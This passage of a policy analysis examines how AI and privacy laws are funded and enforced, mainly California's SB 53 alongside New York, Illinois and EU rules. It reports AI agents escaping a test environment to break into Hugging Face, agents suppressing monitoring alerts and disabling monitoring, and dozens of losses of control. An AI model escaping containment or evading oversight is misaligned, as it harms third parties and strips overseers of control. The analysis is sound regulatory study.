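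The study explains past outcomes better than it predicts future ones. Strong user groups may keep a disclosure system useful, but a useful system also attracts such groups. The six cases are not a random sample. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) extended the work to eighteen policies and found that disclosure systems are frequently ineffective or counterproductive, often because the information is incomplete or irrelevant to the people meant to use it.

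### An agency with protected funding

California voters tried to protect their privacy regulator from neglect when they created it. Proposition 24, a ballot measure they passed in November 2020, established the California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy, and guaranteed it $10 million a year. That amount is adjusted for the cost of living, which protects it from the budget drift described earlier. Legislators can amend the measure only in ways that further its purpose. The agency also deals only with privacy, so nobody can move its staff to unrelated statutes.

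CalPrivacy's budget has grown by 54 per cent in two years. The agency's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes an increase from just over 40 employees and a $12.8 million budget to 54 positions and about $15.8 million. The 2026–27 budget is about $19.7 million and allows for nine more positions, according to *Administrative & Budget Update* (Chitambira, 2026), a presentation by the agency's head of administration. The guaranteed $10 million, before the cost-of-living adjustment, is only about half of the latest budget. The guarantee sets a minimum, but the growth required other money, including the data-broker fees described earlier.

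Enforcement also grew, after a slow start. In March 2025, more than four years after the vote, the agency fined Honda, its first fine under the state's general privacy law outside the data-broker industry. InfoLawGroup's *California Privacy Enforcement* (2026) lists that $632,500 settlement with three others in 2025 and 2026: $345,178 from the clothing brand Todd Snyder, $1.35 million from the retailer Tractor Supply and $1.1 million from PlayOn Sports. In August 2026 the agency fined two data brokers, LocateSmarter ($116,490) and Cybba ($52,400), according to Paul Weiss (2026).

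CalPrivacy is also trying to depend less on complaints. In early 2026 it set up an audits division and hired its first chief privacy auditor, and it sponsored a bill to reward people who report privacy violations, according to *CalPrivacy Director Discusses New Audits Division and Other 2026 Actions to Come* (Cybersecurity Law Report, 2026). New York City had no comparable process for finding violations of its hiring-software law.

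It is too early to say whether protected funding keeps an enforcer active after attention has moved on. The agency is only six years old, and many California legislators and reporters are still interested in privacy. The state attorney general, whose office does not have protected funding, also enforces the general privacy law. Together the two imposed more than $4.22 million in penalties in the first quarter of 2026, according to Paul Weiss' *California Privacy Updates Q1 2026* (2026). California may enforce privacy law whether or not the enforcing office has protected funding.

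A guaranteed budget also doesn't protect an agency against preemption. Alston & Bird's *May Flowers Bring Fresh Insight from CalPrivacy* reports that CalPrivacy has formally opposed the Secure Data Act, a bill in Congress that would displace some of California's stronger privacy protections and its authority to enforce them. If the bill passed, the agency could keep its $10 million a year but have much less law to enforce.

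## What the frontier AI laws provide for their own enforcement

Unlike CalPrivacy, the enforcers of California's frontier AI law have no guaranteed budget. Legislators decide each year how much to give them from the general fund, which also pays for prisons and courts. New York and Illinois instead charge AI developers to fund enforcement, and the European Union gave enforcement to its executive, the European Commission. These differences will matter most in years when no legislator or reporter is asking about safety plans.

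### Similar duties, different enforcers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually called SB 53, after its bill number. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, sets out four main duties for them:

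1. Publish a framework that explains how the developer finds and reduces catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year.
2. Publish a transparency report with every new or substantially modified frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments.
3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models the developer uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.
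4. Report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days.

A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a shorter transparency report, but SB 53 sets penalties only for large developers, so the attorney general could not use it to fine a smaller one that published nothing.

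New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the article that the first version added and replaces it with a new one, so a keyword search for repeals would count the law as repealed before it had taken effect.

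Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the law takes effect in January 2027 but developers do not need an audit until 2028. The duty to publish a framework also starts in 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

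The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that governments still disagree on key definitions, though the broad shape of their rules may be getting clearer.

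| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, main duties 2028 | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Financial regulator and attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
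| Private suits | Only for whistleblowers | None | None | None in the Act, but firms that build on a model can complain |
| Money for enforcement | General fund | Charges on large developers | Includes fees and charges on developers | EU budget |
| Incident reports due | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Regular reports | Three a year to the legislature | One a year from the new office | Audit summary each year | Review of the Act every four years from 2029 |

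### What a violation costs

Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million late in the bill's passage, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. For the smallest developer subject to the penalty, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. By the earlier calculation of when a firm complies, a developer that did not care about its reputation would spend $300,000 on compliance only if it saw at least a 30 per cent chance of paying the full $1 million. With a $10 million maximum, a 3 per cent chance would have been enough.

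The European maximum is much larger, at 3 per cent of revenue, or $600 million for a provider with $20 billion in revenue. A one in 2,000 chance of paying that fine would justify spending the same $300,000. European rules could therefore still have some effect after years without a case, as the TikTok law did when Apple and Google obeyed it against the president's wishes. But providers would have to believe that the Commission could impose such a fine, and it has had the power to do so only since August 2026.

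New York and Illinois triple the maximum penalty for later violations. The higher maximum deters a developer only after someone has established a first violation, so it may have no effect in a state that never brings a case.

A large developer also violates SB 53 if it breaks its own framework. This gives voluntary promises legal force, but it also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to make those promises vague. It is easier to prove that a developer broke a promise to test every model for 30 days than a promise to do "appropriate" testing. If enforcement weakens, frameworks might become more specific, though a developer that expects no penalty also has less reason to put effort into them.

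### Who checks the developers

SB 53 does not require anyone to check whether developers follow their frameworks. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports developers send it, but no official has to read the frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) says that enforcement will therefore depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group wants stricter federal rules, but the statute supports its description. Two of these three sources weaken when public attention falls, because reporters turn to other subjects and a busy attorney general is less likely to suspect a violation.

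*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, takes a more favourable view of SB 53 than Americans for Responsible Innovation does. It says the law relies on developers to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. California's attorney general can demand documents during an investigation and sue developers that violate their frameworks. But someone has to decide to open the investigation, and Americans for Responsible Innovation describes what happens if nobody does. The two views still overlap, because Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

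Ziosi and colleagues also argue that early choices, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape California's approach for years. Romano's point that officials prefer the status quo is a reason to agree, since an office that accepts frameworks with little detail in the first two years will find it hard to demand more later.

SB 53 relies on whistleblowers to make up for the lack of checks. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the developer has broken the law or created a catastrophic danger. A punished employee can sue and recover her lawyers' fees. Once she shows that her disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence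 that it would have punished her anyway.

These suits do not need the attorney general, so they can go ahead even if that office is idle. But they protect the employee and leave the original violation to the attorney general. If an employee told an office where nobody works on AI that her company had stopped assessing its internal models, she would keep her job, but the company could carry on as before. This part of the law would not protect her if she went to a newspaper instead. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits under their laws.

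Illinois does more to ensure that someone monitors compliance. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it meets the law's framework requirements. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

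This audit could continue even if the attorney general did nothing for years. An auditor who expects to return next January has a reason to remind the client of the date. Audit firms would also lobby against losing the work, which is the kind of support that Patashnik found behind lasting reforms. But the developer writes the framework and pays the auditor. An auditor can confirm that a company kept its promises without assessing whether those promises were worthwhile, and a company is more likely to rehire a firm that gives it a clean report.

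Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has raised the same conflict of interest, according to the station's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The suspiciously good audits under New York City's hiring law suggest that this pressure can matter even when there are several auditors in the market.

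California has passed rules for AI auditors but does not yet require audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. From 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to check AI companies' compliance with state law. They may not evaluate their own earlier work or have a financial interest that could affect their judgement, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, with government credentials for organisations that meet further standards.

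A developer can ignore both laws by not buying an audit. It may still want one, because under one of the laws, according to Mondaq, an audit can reduce legal liability for harm. That incentive comes from the courts, so it would remain even if the regulator were inactive. If developers use the same firms for the audits Illinois requires, California's independence rules may improve those audits too, although the rules formally cover only compliance with "state law", which presumably means California's.

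On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to implement both laws faster and moved some deadlines up by about a year. He also told officials to gather experts to consider further changes, including placing independent evaluators inside developers' offices, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January 2027. If his successor, Xavier Becerra, withdraws the order, the later deadlines in the statutes will apply again.

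In November the experts recommended that California license auditors and consider assigning them to developers, so that developers would no longer choose their own. They also wanted incident reports within 48 hours and whistleblower protection for contractors, whom legislators had removed from SB 53 in the same late changes that cut the penalty. According to the governor's account in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would also set baseline standards and require independent testing. The legislature would have to pass most of this, and it does not return until 7 December. If these measures passed, enforcement in California would depend less on whether the attorney general decides to investigate than it does under SB 53.

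### The people and the money

California's 2026–27 budget funds ten posts for SB 53. The California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) lists eight posts for the attorney general's justice department, with $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year afterwards. The Office of Emergency Services gets two posts and $618,000 a year. The money for both agencies comes from the general fund. The budget year began in July 2026, six months after the law took effect.

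These are small sums for such large organisations. The justice department's SB 53 funding is about 0.16 per cent of its $1.4 billion budget. The emergency services office got $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for pets during evacuations, slightly more than it got for SB 53.

Eight posts look less meager when compared with the number of firms. With ten large developers, California would have about one post for each, a far better ratio than workplace-safety inspectors have. The justice department's estimates for online gambling cases suggest how many AI cases those posts might support. The department asked for two lawyers, a secretary and consultants to sue illegal gambling operators, and expected to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The final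 budget gives that team $1.1 million. With twice the money and almost three times the staff, the AI team might handle between two and five cases at once. The lower figure is more realistic, because AI developers could pay for longer litigation than most gambling sites and the same staff must also deal with whistleblowers' reports.

With only two posts at the emergency services office, there is little cover when someone is absent. If ten developers each send a summary every three months, the office receives 40 a year. Two people can easily read that many, but they must also run the reporting system, review incidents and write a yearly report. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee, the bill's fiscal analysis left out the office's costs because of late amendments. The governor's budget then proposed funding them in full.

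Lost expertise may be harder to replace than lost money. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* now works at the emergency services office, which is a good sign for the office's early work. Another has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. Developers can pay far more than a state office, so California may have to train replacements repeatedly. A 2025 bill, SB 69, proposed a permanent programme to build AI expertise in the justice department, with a designated team and yearly reports to the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) recorded no votes against it in the two committees that had considered it by August. A team responsible for AI in general might keep its experts busy when SB 53 produced no cases, but it could also spend most of its time on deepfakes and chatbots.

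Legislators gave the eight posts continuing funding, so they don't have to renew a temporary grant. They could still cut the posts in a recession, or leave the sum unchanged while costs rise, as in the earlier example of drift. A separate fund would not necessarily be safer. California pays for another AI law, on labelling AI-generated content, from a fund of penalties the state wins in consumer cases. The legislature borrowed $280 million from that fund over two years, and the fund's projected balance fell from $216 million to $1.9 million. CalPrivacy's minimum budget is harder for legislators to cut because voters wrote it into law.

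SB 53 creates a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing service for research, but only if a budget funds it. The act's safety duties have no such condition, so developers would still have to publish their frameworks in a year when the state had nobody to read them.

New York's funding source is less exposed to a budget crisis. Its law creates an AI safety office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them. BillTrack50's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* describes similar charges on large AI developers to cover the office's costs. If the office cost $3 million a year and ten developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $300,000, or at most 0.06 per cent of its revenue. Closing the office would save the state almost nothing, because the charges would end too. Illinois also charges developers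 fees and assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

An office that deals only with AI should also be better at keeping its staff working on the subject than a justice department that enforces dozens of other laws. Developers will send their safety reports to this office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An earlier version of the bill would have sent them to the attorney general, who can still sue. A specialised office will hear mostly from the firms it supervises, a weakness that Baumgartner and Jones saw in nuclear regulation, and here those firms also fund the office.

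New York also announced a new AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect. An announcement is weak evidence of capacity, and outsiders will learn more from the number of specialists the unit still employs after the next change of leadership.

The European AI Office is larger than any of the American teams. The Commission put its staff at more than 125 in 2025, but they also promote AI research and industry, and only one of several units works mainly on AI safety. The office can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. SB 53 gives California's enforcers no comparable power to test models. The AI Act also requires the Commission to report to the European Parliament by August 2028 on whether the office has enough powers and resources. The Commission will be judging its own office, but the report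 may draw some attention to staffing in an otherwise quiet year.

### What would continue without an active enforcer

If officials stopped working on these laws but nobody repealed them, developers would probably keep performing some duties and let others lapse, and outsiders could see only part of the change.

| Duty | Likely result of official neglect | Could outsiders notice a lapse? |
|---|---|---|
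| Transparency report with each new model | Mostly continues, perhaps with less detail | Yes, when the model comes out |
| Yearly review of the framework | May lapse | Hardly, since a review that changes nothing need not leave a public trace |
| Summaries of internal risks (California) | May shrink or stop | No, they are confidential |
| Incident reports to a government | May become rarer | Only if the incident becomes public in another way |
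| Yearly audit (Illinois) | Probably continues | Yes, if no summary appears within 30 days |
| Safety documents for the AI Office (EU) | Become less thorough | Mostly not |
| Summary of training data (EU) | Mostly continues | Yes, providers must publish it |
| Yearly government reports | Stop | Yes |

Developers would probably keep publishing transparency reports even if no one enforced the laws, because many did so before any law required it. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that publishing frameworks was already common among major developers, though not all of them gave enough information. Ten years of continued publication would therefore be weak evidence that the laws still had any force. The content of the reports would be better evidence, because describing which tests a developer ran and which ones its model failed takes effort, and a developer can drop such details without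 missing a deadline.

Confidential duties are the most vulnerable to quiet nonenforcement. If a developer stopped sending its internal-risk summaries and the two people at the emergency services office did not follow up, nobody outside would know nine months later. SB 53 exempts these summaries and the incident reports from California's public records law, so a reporter could not use that law to get copies. According to the California Legislature, the bill first required developers to publish their assessments of internal use, but late amendments made them confidential. Legislators had good reasons to protect security information and trade secrets, but they also removed one way for outsiders to notice neglect.

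A low number of incident reports will also be hard to interpret. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, so a costly cyberattack by an AI agent may fall outside that part of the definition. Newsom's order asked the experts to consider adding incidents like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Until legislators change the definition, the state may receive no reports for years even if every developer obeys the law and the office works hard.

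Outsiders could easily check compliance with the visible duties. One person might need a day to find ten developers' frameworks and match recent models to transparency reports, whereas 155 students searched employers' websites for audits. It would again be hard to decide who was covered. Developers often keep the amount of computing they use secret, and a developer could claim that a model fell just below 10^26 operations, or that a new version was not "substantially modified". These excuses would usually sound implausible from the largest developers, but a firm near the threshold could use them for years.

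The thresholds will also become outdated. SB 53 doesn't adjust its $500 million revenue limit for inflation, so at 3 per cent a year it would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years, and the law would cover somewhat smaller firms. But if better methods let a developer train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the computing threshold would exclude it. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but the legislature has to vote on them. New York's financial regulator can make rules under the state's law, so it may be able to adapt some details without a vote if it has staff who follow the technology.

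California also lets its emergency services office designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then follow the federal standard instead. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rules later weaken, so someone has to monitor them. A neglected office might not act for years, and developers could meanwhile report very little without breaking state law.

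Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act has an end date, and none of the ten sections in New York's new article has a heading about expiry. These laws therefore do not have the renewal problem that ended the chemical-plant programme. They also lack the forced review that Romano wanted for laws passed in a hurry, unless legislators pay attention to the yearly reports.

The easiest way to check for official neglect is to see whether officials publish the reports these laws require. SB 53 requires reports from the emergency services office on incidents, the attorney general on whistleblowers and the Department of Technology on definitions. New York's office must also report every year, according to Government Technology, a trade magazine. A missing report would be evidence of neglect under the third part of the test for a faded law. Reporting is also the kind of fixed duty that a court might order an official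 to perform.

California's wording could still give officials an excuse for reporting late. The Department of Technology must report "on or before" 1 January 2027, but the other two offices must report yearly "beginning" on that date, which could mean that they have until the end of 2027. The Assembly's budget committee reads the law as setting a 1 January deadline for the incident report. If none of the three reports has appeared by early 2028, all three will be late under either reading.

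## What has happened to AI laws since they passed

SB 53 requires yearly reports, but none was due in 2026, so the early evidence about the law comes from disputes over particular incidents. The first began less than six weeks after the law took effect.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, a published document on how it handles dangerous capabilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required. If so, OpenAI also broke SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own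 frameworks.

These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in testing.

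OpenAI's reply had weaknesses. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, which was released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped rankings for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

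Ambiguity may still be a good defence. SB 53 bans misleading statements about compliance but excuses those that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. To prove that OpenAI broke its framework, the state would have to persuade a judge to accept the Midas Project's interpretation over that of OpenAI, which wrote it. A developer can also avoid the next dispute by rewriting its framework, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires little more than honesty about a voluntary plan.

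The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. This is weak evidence of neglect under the test for a faded law, because the violation is disputed and an investigation could begin and end without announcement.

### An attack that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

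Constantin, citing Politico, reports that the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, although many people would expect a frontier AI law to cover events like these. Pho (2026) notes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state also said the attack did not meet the threshold for a report. The attack caused no death or injury, so it was not a reportable loss of control.

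A later incident may come closer to the definition. SB 53 also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Whether this met the definition depends on how much it raised the risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI would be the first to judge that. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company sent one.

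Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the narrower law had been a mistake. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill defined safety incidents to include a model acting without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The definition didn't require an injury, so it might well have covered the attack, though OpenAI could have disputed the risk under that bill too.

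On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. It wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

OpenAI proposed to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording would probably not cover an agent that disrupted a hospital's website without reading any private data, or one that took over OpenAI's own systems, which California says has also happened.

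The company may have asked because it sincerely wanted stronger rules after a frightening incident. It may also have hoped to shape an amendment it expected anyway, or to impose the same monitoring costs on competitors. In any case, a regulated firm asked for more regulation while the subject was in the news, and Coffee's theory predicts the opposite for later years. Whether OpenAI still supports the change in a year when the subject is out of the news will be better evidence of its position.

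### A lawsuit under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The suit came less than four months after OpenAI's announcement, whereas Texas took 13 years to use its biometric privacy law.

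The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53 or any other law. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law dates from 1872.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight. He says that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the break-in from Hugging Face days later. The state argues in its nuisance claim that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

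OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that this is the company's own count, and not a count of 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major lab had identified. No court had ruled on any of the claims when the suit was filed.

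SB 53 might still play a role in the case, although the caption does not list it. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a violation of another statute as an "unlawful" practice, so Bonta could argue that OpenAI violated SB 53 without making it a separate claim. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies include the framework OpenAI published under SB 53, the same facts might violate both laws.

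There are still good reasons to prefer the older laws. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, but SB 53's enforcement section provides for fines and does not mention court orders. SB 53 is also mostly limited to catastrophic risks. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can win by proving that OpenAI made misleading statements about its safeguards, without proving that anyone came close to a catastrophe.

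OpenAI's fines under the older law could be much smaller or much larger than under SB 53, depending on how the judge counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53. If a court counted only 80 incidents, the two named defendants would owe at most $400,000 between them. But courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading material about surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

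### The dispute over information

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. His office served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, and he says the company answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri denies this. He told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that the company had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

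Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, thinks the suit could lead a judge to order better monitoring and other safeguards. He also thinks the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. But a settlement could end the case before much of that evidence became public. Myrow also notes that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, which may take years.

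The European Commission can get information more directly, because it can fine a provider that refuses a request for documents or gives an incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is the same as for other violations of the AI Act, and the Commission can fine the provider without proving that its model was unsafe. Officials normally need answers before they can build a larger case, so requests for information would be a useful early sign of activity. But the Commission could send many requests without ever using the replies, so decisions based on those replies would be better evidence that it was enforcing the Act.

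### If SB 53 goes unused

Other states have also acted under general laws. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird led a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI after the attack. The coalition included Pennsylvania, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Neither state has a law like SB 53. Florida had sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's effects on users, with ten counts that included deceptive practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Eight more states brought similar suits in October. Reuters and the Associated Press described these suits in their coverage of California's, and neither mentioned a case under SB 53.

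This gives some support to Dickinson's view that general rules on fraud and harm can deal with new technology. A law from 1872 does not become outdated when developers start using less computing power. Another advantage is that lawyers have used it many times.

However, general laws are a poor substitute for SB 53 in a year without an incident. Bonta had a victim, a public announcement and months of news coverage to work from. If a developer stopped sending its internal-risk summaries and nothing bad happened, it would not have publicly deceived anyone or disturbed anyone's property. SB 53 is largely meant to inform officials of dangers before they cause harm, and lawsuits filed after an attack don't do that.

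SB 53 might still help the state use older laws. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks, and the attorney general can compare the promises in them with what a developer did. This benefit would not appear in a count of SB 53 cases. It is hard to measure in OpenAI's case because the company published its framework before the law required one.

Another possibility is that the large lawsuit takes staff away from routine checks, so that nobody reads the frameworks even if the state wins the case. The complaint lists eight lawyers below Bonta, and legislators funded eight posts for SB 53 in the whole justice department. These may be different people, but AI experts are scarce, and a department suing OpenAI will want their help.

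California also has a financial interest in the companies it regulates. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this investment helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. (The newspaper says the total was about 90 per cent of all American venture capital and also three times as much as the other states combined, which cannot both be right.) Bonta sued despite this interest, but if investment collapsed, the state would have less money for enforcement and officials might worry more about driving the companies away.

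### Colorado and Europe revise their laws

Legislators have already weakened two other AI laws, although neither change concerned the safety duties of frontier developers. Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, was one of the first broad American laws on AI. It covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, and required their developers and the organisations that used them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Those organisations also had to tell people about the systems and assess their effects. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

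Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado act with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on changes, and in August 2025, at a special session Polis had called mainly to deal with the budget, they postponed the act to the end of June 2026. They replaced it in May 2026, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026).

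The original act therefore never applied to anyone. Under the earlier classification, the delay was a weakening amendment, and the replacement was a repeal combined with a new law. The original act could not have faded, because enforcement never began.

Democrats held Colorado's governorship and both chambers throughout, which fits the earlier warning that a party with full control of a state can easily change its own laws. Colorado's experience also suggests that a law can lose force while people are paying close attention. Companies started lobbying before the act passed and had two more years to lobby before they had to comply. SB 53 has been less exposed to this kind of opposition. It applies mainly to about ten developers, whereas Colorado's act would have applied to a great many employers, lenders and software firms that provided local jobs and had support from local legislators.

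The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit decisions, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. It moves the duties to December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another.

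The change took effect six days before the first of those duties would have started. It also weakened the law, even though the duties remain in the text, because the people they were meant to protect must wait another 16 months for some of those protections. The duties on general-purpose models, which include the frontier rules, stayed on schedule.

A delay is less serious than repeal if officials use the time to finish the standards and train staff, but it can also give companies time to ask for another delay. The American law on reporting clinical trial results shows the risk, because officials could not impose fines until long after the scandals that led to it. If Europe's high-risk duties start in 2028, the politicians who passed them in 2024 may have left office, and the companies affected will have had four years to lobby.

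### xAI's challenge to a disclosure law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on the same day as SB 53, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued at the end of December 2025 to stop the state from enforcing it. The company argued that the law would force it to give away trade secrets without compensation and would violate its right to free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued.

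The challenge counts as attempted court invalidation, and its free-speech argument could be used against laws that require safety frameworks as well as laws about training data. American courts generally let governments require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their products, but they are more sceptical when a law makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject. On this basis, a federal appeals court struck down the part of the conflict-minerals rule that would have made companies say their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

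Musk's social media company X had already won a similar case in California. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a law that made large platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The state later settled and agreed not to enforce those parts. Those parts lost force publicly, less than three years after the law passed.

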